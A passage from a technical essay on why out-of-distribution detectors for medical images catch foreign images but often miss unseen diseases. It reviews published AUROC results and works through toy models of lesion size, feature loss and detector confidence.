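One remedy is to include scans from an unfamiliar hospital among the ordinary test images, so that a detector can no longer raise its score by recognising the hospital. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that grades brain tumours on MRI. Of the 155 ordinary test scans, 80 came from a hospital in Bern that had supplied none of the training scans. A detector that reacted strongly to a new hospital would have wrongly flagged these scans and scored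 lower.

Their detector learns a reversible transformation that turns the features of training images into a standard bell-shaped distribution. Because the transformation is reversible, the detector can estimate how likely a new image's features would be among the training images, and it flags the unlikely ones.

The gap was wide. Scans of the abdomen and lower spine both had an AUROC of 1.00. The four datasets with other diagnoses averaged 0.68:

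| Brain scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.85 |
| After epilepsy surgery | 0.67 |
| Healthy adults | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 0.59 |

Images of healthy adults are foreign to this model because it was trained only to grade tumours. Without them the average is 0.70, which barely changes the result.

The stroke scans come from the same public project that Gutbrod and colleagues used. In their test, the five best distance scores had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.98 for strokes, compared with 0.59 here. A detector would show this kind of drop if it could no longer rely on differences between hospitals. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the two teams used different detectors and trained different classifiers for different tasks. Gutbrod and colleagues also excluded scans with strokes outside a central block of the brain, which probably made their test easier.

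A second experiment by Lotfi and colleagues shows how a loose definition of "near" can inflate a detector's score. They trained a model to identify abdominal organs in crosswise CT slices shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The four datasets they treated as near averaged 0.90, including 0.98 and 0.99 for two collections of chest X-rays. A chest X-ray differs from an abdominal CT slice in body region and machine type, so it would count as far under most of the rules described earlier.

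The other two near datasets were CT slices of the same abdominal organs cut in different directions, and the detector scored 0.78 and 0.86 on them. None of the four datasets tested whether the detector could recognise a disease missing from its training, so the 0.90 doesn't measure that ability, although the label "near" may lead readers to think it does.

Confounding doesn't explain every high score. The researchers had slides of the three lung adenocarcinomas both from the archive that supplied the ordinary lung slides and from other archives. If ZIO had relied on differences between archives, its scores should have dropped on cancer slides from the same archive as the ordinary ones.

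| Cancer | Same archive as the ordinary slides | Other archives |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.96 |
| Colon | 0.99 | 0.97 and 0.99 |
| Pancreas | 0.97 | 0.97 |

They hardly changed, so ZIO's whole-slide scores for these cancers appear to reflect the tissue rather than the collection the slides came from. The same check can't be done for the rare lung cancers or the non-cancerous conditions, because all their foreign slides came from different collections than the ordinary ones. Their scores of 0.87 and 0.97 could therefore be somewhat too high.

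### What a pooled score hides

Many papers report one AUROC for all foreign images together. Suppose a detector scores 0.99 on far inputs and 0.61 on near ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. The pooled AUROC is (0.99 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.80. A detector that scores 0.80 on both groups would have the same pooled AUROC but behave very differently in a hospital.

The calculation works because the AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one ordinary and one foreign image, that the detector ranks correctly. If the ordinary images stay the same, the pooled figure is the average of the separate figures, weighted by the number of foreign images in each group. The result therefore depends on the mix of foreign images chosen for the test set. If 90% of them were far inputs, the first detector would score 0.95 without any improvement.

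In their brain tumour test, Lotfi and colleagues report a pooled AUROC of 0.846 over 2,059 foreign scans, which equals the average of their separate results weighted by number of scans. The weighted average is 0.69 for the 620 scans from the four datasets with other diagnoses, and 0.91 for the other 1,439 scans. More than half of those 1,439 are tumour scans that the researchers altered by computer to imitate ten kinds of fault, such as patient movement, noise or blurring. The detector caught five of the ten kinds perfectly.

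If the other diagnoses had made up a tenth of the foreign scans instead of nearly a third, the pooled AUROC would have been about 0.89, even though the detector would still have detected strokes poorly.

Averages across tasks can also mislead. Last-layer Mahalanobis distance has an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.79 over the three tasks of Gutbrod and colleagues, but it scores 0.63 on tissue, 0.76 on surgical images and 0.96 on brain MRI, where scanner differences may account for much of the score.

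## A disease changes little of the image

One explanation for the gap is that an unseen disease gives a detector much less to work with than a foreign image does. The argument has four premises:

1. A foreign image differs from the training images almost everywhere.
2. A lesion, meaning an area of diseased tissue, changes only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image.
3. Most detectors reduce the whole image to a single score, so a small changed area moves the score only slightly.
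4. Body size, anatomy and exposure also move the score from one patient to the next, and by more than the lesion does.

If all four are true, a detector can flag a knee X-ray but accept a chest X-ray with a nodule, even when it correctly measures how unusual each pixel is.

### How much of the film a nodule fills

For example, a round nodule 10 mm across has an area of about 79 mm². A chest film of 350 by 430 mm has an area of 150,500 mm², so the nodule covers about 0.05% of it.

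Suppose a detector scores every pixel for strangeness and averages the scores. Ordinary pixels score 1 and nodule pixels score 10. A nodule raises the scan's average from 1 to about 1.005, an increase of 0.5%. If every pixel in a photograph of a cat scores 10, the photograph's average is 10, which is 900% higher than a normal scan's.

Whether a rise of 0.5% stands out depends on how much the average varies between patients who have no nodule. If the standard deviation across those patients is 1.2%, the nodule raises the average by about 0.4 standard deviations.

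A simple model turns this shift into an AUROC. Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve, and the scores of images with the disease follow another of the same width, centred d standard deviations higher. Take one image at random from each group. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

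AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images lies 1.645 standard deviations above their mean, so the detector misses a share Φ(1.645 − d) of diseased images.

| Shift in standard deviations (d) | AUROC | Missed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 89% |
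| 0.1 | 0.53 | 94% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the diseased ones, so the score is barely useful at d = 0.4.

A lesion takes up an even smaller share of a three-dimensional scan. In a chest CT covering 350 by 350 by 300 mm, a 10 mm nodule fills about 0.0014% of the volume.

On the same assumptions, a mass 32 mm across would cover ten times as much of the film as the nodule and shift the score by about 4 standard deviations, so the detector would almost always catch it. But in chest X-ray tests by Cao and colleagues, no detector did better than guessing on the held-out findings, which included masses and enlarged hearts as well as nodules. An enlarged heart changes a large part of the image but may still be hard to detect because healthy hearts also vary in size. If so, the fourth premise matters more than the second.

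### Changing part of an image or all of it

Smoky frames from gallbladder operations give a rough test of whether detectors do better when a change covers more of the image. Gutbrod and colleagues labeled the smoke medium if the instrument was still clearly visible and heavy if it wasn't. The all-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.46 for medium smoke and 0.84 for heavy smoke. Of the 24 detectors, 23 did better on heavy smoke. Heavy smoke is thicker as well as more widespread, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of area.

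An AUROC of 0.46 means that the detector tended to score the smoky frames as slightly more ordinary than the clear ones. This may be because of how Gutbrod and colleagues divided the videos. The clear test frames came from one operation that was not in the classifier's training data, whereas four of the five operations that supplied smoky test frames had also supplied training images. Differences between patients may therefore have affected the scores more than the smoke did, as the fourth premise would predict.

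*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer test. The ordinary images were brain MRI scans of patients with a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. The researchers damaged scans by computer, either across the whole image or only inside one randomly placed box.

One of their detectors uses only brightness. It counts how many points in the scan have each level of brightness, ignoring where they are, and measures how far the counts are from those of the most similar training scan. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary scans, it missed none of the scans with simulated movement or with spikes across the whole image, but it missed 47% of the scans with damage inside a box.

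Another detector had the opposite pattern. Its developers trained it to find artificially altered patches, and it scores a scan by its 100 most suspicious points instead of averaging over all points. It missed 30% of the scans with damage in a box, 73% of those with simulated movement and 88% of those with spikes. Vasiliuk and colleagues warn that its training closely resembled the boxed damage, which gave it an advantage there. Even with that advantage, its AUROC on the boxed damage was 0.77, slightly below the brightness detector's 0.81. Its failure on the spikes shows that a change across the whole image is easy to detect only with some scores.

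### A new tumour from the same scanner

A new scanner can change every pixel slightly, so a detector may respond far more to the scanner than to the disease. Gutbrod and colleagues used tissue images that allow a direct comparison, because some of the unfamiliar tumours share a scanner, institution and stain with the training images. The table shows results for the all-layer Mahalanobis score, the best of their 24 detectors.

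| Main difference from the training images | AUROC | Ordinary images flagged when catching 95% of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner only, first set | 0.99 | 4% |
| Scanner only, second set | 1.00 | 1% |
| Tumour, species, scanner and institution | 0.99 | 2% |
| Tumour only, first set | 0.72 | 84% |
| Tumour only, second set | 0.74 | 87% |

A change of scanner was enough for almost perfect detection, but detection was worse when only the tumour changed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the score's success comes from differences in how the images were made.

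These results also give a rough check on the bell-curve model. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. With that shift, the model predicts that a threshold that catches 95% of the tumour images would flag about 80% of the ordinary ones, close to the 84% in the table.

The score is sensitive to scanners because it includes the early layers of the network. The first layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels in a window a few pixels wide by fixed weights and adds the results. If the weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, the total is large wherever the image goes from bright to dark, so the filter marks vertical edges. If the weights are positive for red and negative for blue, it measures colour. The window is too small to contain a whole cell, but a scanner that records slightly different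 colours changes the filter's output at every position.

Later layers combine these outputs over wider areas. Training adjusts the later layers to separate the classes, so they tend to lose differences in colour or sharpness that don't help with that task.

The foreign examples that helped set the score's layer weights may have made the score respond more strongly to scanners. Of the 32 slides that Gutbrod and colleagues set aside from the unfamiliar tumours, 23 also differed in scanner or stain, so weights that favour early layers would do well on this set.

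Whether that response is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that a model should cope with differences in cameras and image compression, and that a detector should flag only changes in content. By this standard, the all-layer score is at fault because it reacts most strongly to changes that a detector should ignore.

### An unseen disease that brightness alone can catch

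Vasiliuk and colleagues tested their detectors on 262 scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The scans were the same type of MRI as the schwannoma scans and came from the same scanner model. The brightness detector missed none of them and had an AUROC of 1.00, which seems to contradict the argument that detectors miss unseen diseases.

A glioblastoma can be large, but the tumour alone probably didn't produce this result. The scans came from another collection, and scans from the same scanner model can still differ in settings and processing. The same detector also scored 1.00 on schwannoma scans from other scanners, where the disease hadn't changed. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that any two of their datasets may also differ in ways other than the one named.

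The test also allowed a shortcut. Every ordinary scan contained a schwannoma, which the software had to outline. A detector that used only the size of the outlined area missed 1% of the glioblastomas and none of the healthy brains, but 74% of the schwannomas from other scanners. It was probably reacting to the absence of a schwannoma, so these results don't show whether it could recognise a glioblastoma.

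Their chest CT results are harder to explain away. Here the ordinary scans showed lung nodules:

| Chest CT model given | AUROC of brightness detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Head scans | 1.00 | 0% |
| Liver scans | 0.89 | 51% |
| COVID-19 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Nodules, other scanners | 0.73 | 88% |

The detector caught every head scan. But it detected COVID-19 about as well as it detected liver scans, which show the wrong part of the body, and better than it detected scans from a new scanner. The COVID-19 scans came from other collections too, so the disease may not account for the full 0.88. Still, COVID-19 can affect large parts of both lungs, and a whole-image score can pick up a change that large. The argument about area therefore applies to small or faint lesions, but not to all unseen diseases.

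### Models of how likely an image is

A separate model of the training images doesn't depend on a classifier, so it might seem to avoid the problem. One common type estimates the likelihood of an image by predicting each pixel from the pixels before it. The logarithm of the image's likelihood is the sum of the logarithms for the individual pixels:

log p(image) = log p(pixel 1) + log p(pixel 2 given pixel 1) + …

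The 10 mm nodule would account for only about 520 of these terms on a million-pixel X-ray. Ribs, lung texture and image noise would account for most of the rest, and the total of those terms varies from patient to patient.

Likelihood models can also fail on far inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the foreign images than to the familiar kind. They found the same ordering in three types of model, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference.

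Their explanation involves only the average and spread of the pixel values. The two collections have similar average values, but the house numbers vary less around them. For a simplified version of the model, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood near the shared average by a quadratic curve. The difference between the two collections is then roughly

½ × curvature × (variance of house numbers − variance of photographs)

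The curvature is negative because the likelihood falls away from its peak. The difference in variance is also negative, because house numbers have lower totals than photographs in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1). The product of the two is positive, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers. It also predicts that making pictures greyer raises their likelihood, and this happened when Nalisnick and colleagues tried it.

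House numbers are far inputs for this model, so the experiment doesn't explain why near inputs are harder to detect. But it weakens the first premise, because an image can differ from the training images almost everywhere and still get a more ordinary score than they do. The failure also depends on which collection is used for training, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign the photographs a higher likelihood.

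### Removing the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure and largely corrects it. A likelihood model trained on small pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits had an AUROC of 0.09, so it almost always rated the digit as more typical than the clothing. The likelihood closely followed the share of completely black pixels, with a correlation of 0.85. Digits leave more of the picture black, and black areas are easy to predict.

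Their correction uses a second model, trained on copies of the same images in which they had replaced some pixels at random. The damage destroys most of the shapes but leaves the general background statistics, so the second model learns mainly the background. The new score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

score = log p(image, full model) − log p(image, background model)

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and the score depends on the objects. This correction raised the AUROC from 0.09 to 0.996 on the test with digits and from 0.10 to 0.93 on the test with house numbers.

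The correction helped much less with near inputs. Ren and colleagues also trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes that scientists discovered later. This resembles detecting an unseen disease, since the new bacteria are the expected kind of input but belong to no known class. The equivalent of the black background was the share of the DNA letters G and C, which affected the likelihood whether or not the sequence belonged to a known class. Correcting for it raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.76.

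Background statistics therefore explain almost all of the failure on digits, but only part of the failure on bacteria. New classes that were genetically further from the known ones were generally easier to detect. A sequence of 250 letters may also contain too little information to tell closely related bacteria apart, and no correction for background could fix that.

Likelihood scores have a similar problem with text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) trained models on a few categories of news stories or encyclopedia entries and tested them on the remaining categories. A score based on the classifier's confidence consistently beat one based on the likelihood of the text. Estimating the likelihood of a classifier's features instead of pixels doesn't remove the difficulty either. The detector that Lotfi and colleagues used on brain MRI does this, and it still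 did poorly on strokes.

### Models that rebuild the image

The usual autoencoder score is the average difference between an image and its rebuilt version. A small lesion barely changes that average. If the autoencoder rebuilds the nodule badly, the error covers only 0.05% of the film, while small errors along every rib and blood vessel add up over the rest. If the autoencoder is flexible enough to rebuild the nodule well, even that small signal disappears.

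Vasiliuk and colleagues give only second-hand evidence on these models. They left them out of their tests because, in a 2022 competition on medical images, such models did substantially worse than detectors trained on artificial anomalies. They also cite another group's work on the severe limitations of autoencoders in a similar setting. Neither source shows how much of the weakness comes from averaging over the whole image.

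### Radiologists can see the lesion

A radiologist can spot a 10 mm nodule on a chest X-ray even though it fills only 0.05% of the film. In the 2026 chest X-ray competition, radiologists confirmed unseen findings in 79 images, so the evidence was visible in those images. A score that fails on such images loses information they contain.

Software can find small lesions too. Vasiliuk and colleagues trained a network to outline lung nodules on CT, where a nodule fills a tiny part of the scan. On new scans, its outlines had an average overlap score of 0.50 with the correct ones (0 is no overlap, 1 is a perfect match), and it marked about five false nodules per scan. Even this imperfect result would be impossible if the nodules left no usable trace in the image. The network classifies each point separately, so the rest of the chest doesn't dilute the nodule's signal.

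The small size of a lesion therefore limits scores that average over the whole image. A detector that scored regions separately would avoid this limit. However, the network that outlines nodules learned from labelled nodules, and radiologists have studied the diseases they look for. A detector has no examples of an unseen disease to help it tell which of many small oddities matter.

Vasiliuk and colleagues had a version of this problem when they combined the uncertainty at each point in a scan into one score. For one method, averaging only over the area the network had outlined worked better. But such a score leaves out anything unusual outside that area, and it can't be used to rank a scan in which the network outlines nothing. For two other methods, averaging over the whole scan worked better.

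Size also can't explain the misses on tissue images. Gutbrod and colleagues cut their slides into crops only 50 pixels wide, so tissue from the unfamiliar cancer fills each one. Yet the last-layer Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.52 on the two tumour sets from the original scanner. Either the two kinds of tissue look very similar at this scale, or the network removed the difference before its last layer.

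## The model may never have learned the features that show the disease

A second explanation for the gap is that the network computes nothing that would reveal the disease, whatever its size. The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a network only for features that help to separate the training classes.
2. An unseen disease may show in other properties of the image.
3. A distance score depends only on the features, so it can't respond to a property that they leave out.

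If all three are true, a disease can be plain to a radiologist while the detector scores the image as ordinary.

*Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) supports the first premise by calculating how much information a classifier needs. Naming one of k classes takes about log₂ k bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two bits are enough for three classes, and a chest X-ray model that reports ten findings separately needs at most ten bits. Garrepalli therefore expects training to discard information that doesn't help with the task.

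But the count is only a minimum. A network typically passes hundreds of numbers to its decision layer, and these can hold much more than ten bits. The network may therefore keep a feature that would reveal an unseen disease, even though training does not favor keeping it.

### What a distance score can register

Mahalanobis distance shows why the third premise holds. An image x gets the score

score(x) = smallest value, over all classes k, of (f(x) − m_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − m_k)

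As before, f(x) is the list of the image's features, m_k is the average of those features for class k, and S describes how the features vary. S is the same for all classes, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number.

The image enters this formula only through f(x). Two images with the same features get the same score, however different they look.

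Suppose a chest X-ray had only two properties, the cloudiness of the lungs and the width of the air gap between the lung and the chest wall. A network learns to tell healthy chests from chests with pneumonia. Cloudiness averages 2 in healthy chests and 8 in pneumonia, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Neither class has an air gap, so measuring the gap would not correct any training errors, and the network learns to measure only cloudiness.

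Now the network receives two X-rays, one of a healthy patient and one of a patient whose collapsed lung has left a 20 mm gap. Both X-rays have a cloudiness of 3.

| Image | Cloudiness | Air gap | Squared distance from cloudiness alone | Squared distance from both properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest | 3 | 0 mm | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung | 3 | 20 mm | 1 | 101 |

The last column assumes that small measurement errors give the gap a standard deviation of 2 mm in ordinary images, so a 20 mm gap adds (20/2)² = 100. If the score uses only cloudiness, the two images get the same score. If cloudiness also varies in the same way among patients with a collapsed lung as among healthy ones, a random collapsed-lung image outscores a random healthy image exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. No other formula that uses only cloudiness could raise it.

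The same detector can still catch a photograph of a cat. If the photograph has a "cloudiness" of 40, its squared distance from the nearer class is (40 − 8)² = 1,024. A real network has hundreds of features, and a photograph would have to match a known class on nearly all of them to pass. An X-ray of a collapsed lung already matches on most of them, because most of the picture is an ordinary chest. Missing features would therefore explain why detectors catch foreign images but miss unseen diseases.

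### Dogs among the cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, built a real version of this toy case by training a network on everyday photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of new pictures of these classes correctly. But when they used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in the training data, its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

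A dog fills much of its photograph, so the signal wasn't small. But a model can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs. It can use fur, ears and four legs, which dogs also have. When Li and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

Training on three classes is an extreme case, so they also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The foreign images were objects from other classes, textures, and plants and animals from a nature collection. For each network, they trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ordinary images from foreign ones. The oracle learns from labeled features of both kinds of image, an advantage no real detector has.

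On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues count its remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) as irreducible, meaning no score computed from those features could remove it.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong. The oracle is linear, so it can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space. If ordinary images surrounded a cluster of foreign ones, separating them would require a curved boundary, which Mahalanobis distance has. The oracle's error is better read as an estimate of how much information the features lack.

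### Too many irrelevant features

A network may keep the useful feature and the detector may still fail, because the distance adds up contributions from all the others. Suppose a disease shifts one feature by three standard deviations and leaves the rest alone, and all features vary independently. A calculation gives these results:

| Features in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The useful one | 0.97 |
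| The useful one and 31 others | 0.76 |
| The useful one and 511 others | 0.58 |

The disease adds an average of 9 to the squared distance in every row, but with 512 features, that distance already varies between ordinary images with a standard deviation of 32. The disease's effect is diluted among the features, much as a nodule is diluted among a million pixels.

Li and colleagues measured how much this harms detection. They pooled the features of ordinary and foreign images, found the directions in which these vary most, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. Dropping the other directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

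This lets them divide a detector's error into parts. In an invented example, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, which is an error of 0.25. The best selection of features raises the AUROC to 0.86, so irrelevant features account for 0.11 of the error. The oracle reaches 0.90, so indistinguishable features account for another 0.10. The remaining 0.04 is unexplained. For two of the four real networks, both vision transformers, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the gap between the distance score and the oracle.

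A developer can't make the same selection, because Li and colleagues needed the foreign images to find it. The selection also doesn't carry over from one kind of foreign image to another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with new object classes made detection of textures and of the nature photographs significantly worse. If diseases behave similarly, adjusting a detector to catch nodules could make it worse at catching a collapsed lung. Cao and colleagues set up their detectors with one held-out chest disease and had no success on the other three. That result fits this explanation but could have other causes.

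Li and colleagues' evidence on features comes only from natural images. Medical classifiers usually have far fewer than 1,000 classes, which makes them more like the network that missed the dogs. But medical images vary less than natural ones, so it isn't clear that the proportions would be the same.

### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that successful detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. This would explain how detectors can work even when a network has no features for new things.

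Their argument starts with the class output, a weighted sum of the features. Many features are positive when a certain pattern, such as a wheel, is present and zero when it is absent. An unfamiliar object contains fewer of the patterns the network learned, so fewer features are positive and even the highest class output is low. A detector can use that low output to flag the image.

In a network trained on six classes of small photographs, images from those classes had about 10 features above a given level, while images from four new classes had about 6.

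Dietterich and Guyer then looked for the features responsible. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, then blurred the object in each picture while leaving the background sharp. Any feature that changed must have depended on the object. For the unfamiliar picture that triggered the strongest warning, they added up how much each type of feature had lowered the class output. Features that normally signal the object's presence accounted for 6.2 of the total drop of about 7.5. Across 857 unfamiliar pictures, the same type of feature produced almost all the variation in the score.

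The hypothesis also implies that a familiar object should look new if something obscures it. The detector separated sharp familiar objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.67, which fell to 0.54 when Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects.

They compare the networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. Kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines were later almost blind to lines in the other direction. A network may likewise register only the kinds of variation its training images contained.

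The hypothesis rests on the observation that unfamiliar images have smaller features overall, but this doesn't hold for every network. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier detector was built on the opposite finding, and that in some networks the pattern differs from class to class.

### Features that the last step suppresses

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest why class outputs respond so little to new features. To keep classes apart, training gives each class near-zero weights for many features that matter to other classes. These weights remove most of the features' effect on that class's output, which they call attenuation. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the suppressed features often contain the evidence that an image is unfamiliar, so a detector should use the features both before and after the weights are applied.

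In their ImageNet example, images of one class had an average class output of 8.96, and the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently placed in that class had an average of 8.14. These outputs are hard to tell apart, but the features were clearly different. A score comparing the features with the class average was 0.65 for the familiar images and 0.37 for the unfamiliar ones.

An invented chest classifier shows how both hypotheses apply to a photograph and to a scan with one added lesion. Its "healthy" class has a weight of 2 for a feature that responds to normal lungs and 0.01 for one that responds to small round spots.

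| Image | Normal-lung feature | Round-spot feature | Output for "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan | 4 | 0 | 8.0 |
| The same scan with a nodule | 4 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Photograph of a cat | 1 | 10 | 2.1 |

The photograph gets a low output because its normal-lung feature is weak. In the scan with the nodule, that feature is still strong, so the output doesn't fall, and even rises slightly. A distance score could still catch the nodule, because the second feature, which responds to round spots, has moved from 0 to 10. If the network had never learned that feature, neither kind of detector could tell the scans with and without the nodule apart.

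Attenuation can also fail on a far input. If the cat's whiskers and eyes raised the second feature to 600, it would still add 6 points despite its small weight, and the output for "healthy" would be 8. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe this as one way unfamiliar images get high outputs.

Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure when a picture contains a familiar object beside a new one, because the familiar object activates all its usual features. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. That is practical in a street scene, but a nodule has no obvious outline for general software to find.

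*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) similarly argues that small flaws in otherwise normal pictures are hard to catch because the rest of the picture has familiar features. Its comparison of earlier methods shows how much scale matters. A method that compares small patches had an AUROC of 0.99 on a standard collection of small defects but only 0.67 on new classes of object. A method that compares whole images had an AUROC of 0.86 on the defects and 0.99 on the new classes.

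The problem is worse when an unseen disease closely resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to known ones that a network confidently confuses them.

A boat is recognized by features present in the picture, whereas a chest X-ray is healthy partly because signs of disease are absent. If an unseen disease activates none of the learned disease features, the classifier may therefore label the image healthy. Detectors should also do better on diseases that hide normal structures, such as a large collection of fluid over the lower lung, than on diseases that only add something small.

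### Evidence from surgery and tumours

Surgical smoke is a medical example of a visible change that barely affects the features, if Gutbrod and colleagues are right that their instrument classifier encodes little of it. They expected an organ classifier to respond more, but did not train one to check. Smoke is also a covariate shift, so the example supports the mechanism without showing that it happens with diseases. It may fit the attenuation hypothesis better. A score called Residual measures how far an image's features extend in directions where the training images hardly vary. Gutbrod and colleagues describe it as robust on medium smoke, while a score based on class outputs had an AUROC of 0.24, far below chance. If Residual is robust there, the last layer kept some trace of the smoke that the class outputs lost. That trace can't have been strong overall, because Residual averaged only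 0.57 over medium and heavy smoke.

The tumours from the original scanner come closer to an unseen disease. On both sets, Mahalanobis distance did worse when it used only the last layer than when it used all layers. One would expect this if the network's early layers still carried some information about the new tumour and later layers removed it. However, some of the all-layer version's advantage may come from the foreign examples that helped set its weights.

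Another medical result goes against a prediction of the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer expected the highest class output to beat Mahalanobis distance, since it uses only the features relevant to each class, and on all five of their photograph tests it did. On the near inputs of the medical benchmark the order is reversed:

| Near inputs | Highest class output | Mahalanobis distance, last layer |
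|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Surgery | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Brain MRI | 0.49 | 0.96 |

Distance scores pick up differences between scanners, which probably explains part of this reversal, especially for brain MRI. The reversal therefore doesn't refute the familiarity hypothesis for unseen diseases, but a result from photographs clearly can't replace a test on medical images.

### Features learned for one disease can respond to another

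One objection is that a feature learned from one disease can also respond to others. A feature that responds to cloudy lungs in pneumonia, for example, will probably respond to bleeding or to a tumour. Many networks also begin with features from other tasks. Gutbrod and colleagues started all three of their classifiers from networks trained on everyday photographs or videos and then adjusted every weight, so the classifiers' features did not come from the medical classes alone.

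An experiment by Dietterich and Guyer supports the objection. They trained one network on 10 classes of photograph and another on the same 10 plus 80 more, then tested both on 10 classes neither had seen. Both detectors used only the outputs for the original 10 classes. The 80 extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, so features learned for some classes do help detect others.

But the same experiment also supports the original explanation. If adding classes improves detection that much, the smaller network must have lacked useful features. The improvement came mostly through familiarity, since new classes still activated fewer features than known ones, and detection with Mahalanobis distance improved only from 0.54 to 0.59.

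A feature can reveal an unseen disease only if it responds to that disease differently from how it responds to every known class. The features that the network had learned for cats presumably responded strongly to dogs too, which is why it confused the two. Similarly, a cloudiness feature that reacts to a tumour as it does to pneumonia makes the tumour look more familiar. A patient whose tumour is mistaken for pneumonia may at least get a second look, but that is unlikely if the tumour is mistaken for a healthy chest.

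Stronger evidence that class labels can't be the whole cause comes from models trained without them. Garrepalli expected such models to have the advantage, because an autoencoder must rebuild the whole image and so should keep more of the evidence that training on class labels might remove. Yet when Cao and colleagues plotted the features of their chest X-ray autoencoder, the held-out diseases were mixed in with the ordinary images. A two-dimensional plot can hide a real separation, and an autoencoder may drop a small lesion because it contributes little to the rebuilding error.

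### How to find where the information is lost

Comparing detectors is not enough to separate these possibilities, because any of them could produce the same low AUROC. Garrepalli proposes two oracles. The first, similar to the one Li and colleagues used later, is a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate known from new classes using only the original network's features. The second repeats the test after retraining the network itself with the new classes included.

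Cao and colleagues' chest X-rays would suit this design. A researcher would train a network on the 10 known findings and measure an ordinary detector on collapsed lungs. The next step would be to train the first oracle on that network's features, using labelled collapsed lungs. Finally the researcher would retrain the network with collapsed lungs among its classes and train the oracle again. If the ordinary detector does badly, the two oracles indicate why:

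| Oracle on the original features | Oracle on the retrained features | Likely cause of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The score doesn't use information that the features contain |
| Poor | Good | The original training left the information out |
| Poor | Poor | The image contains too little evidence, or the network's design can't extract it |

On standard collections of photographs, Garrepalli found that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

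In a medical version, the known and held-out diseases should come from the same hospitals and scanners. Otherwise the oracle will learn to recognise the scanner, and the features will look better than they are. Images from one patient should never appear in both training and testing. The test should try a curved boundary as well as a flat one, since a flat one can miss information in the features. Rare diseases are harder to test, because an oracle with 512 features and 40 examples may fail for lack of examples even if the features are good. Each disease also needs its own test, because features that reveal a collapsed lung may contain no information about a nodule.

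## Confidence does not measure whether a disease is known

A network may compute features that would reveal an unseen disease and still give a confident answer. Its confidence depends on how much higher the best-fitting known class scores than the others, but a detector needs to establish whether any known class fits the image at all. Even when none fits, one class still scores highest, and its lead may be large enough to produce high confidence.

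### How class outputs become a probability

Classifiers that choose a single answer usually turn their class outputs into probabilities with the softmax formula. If z_k is the output for class k, then

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

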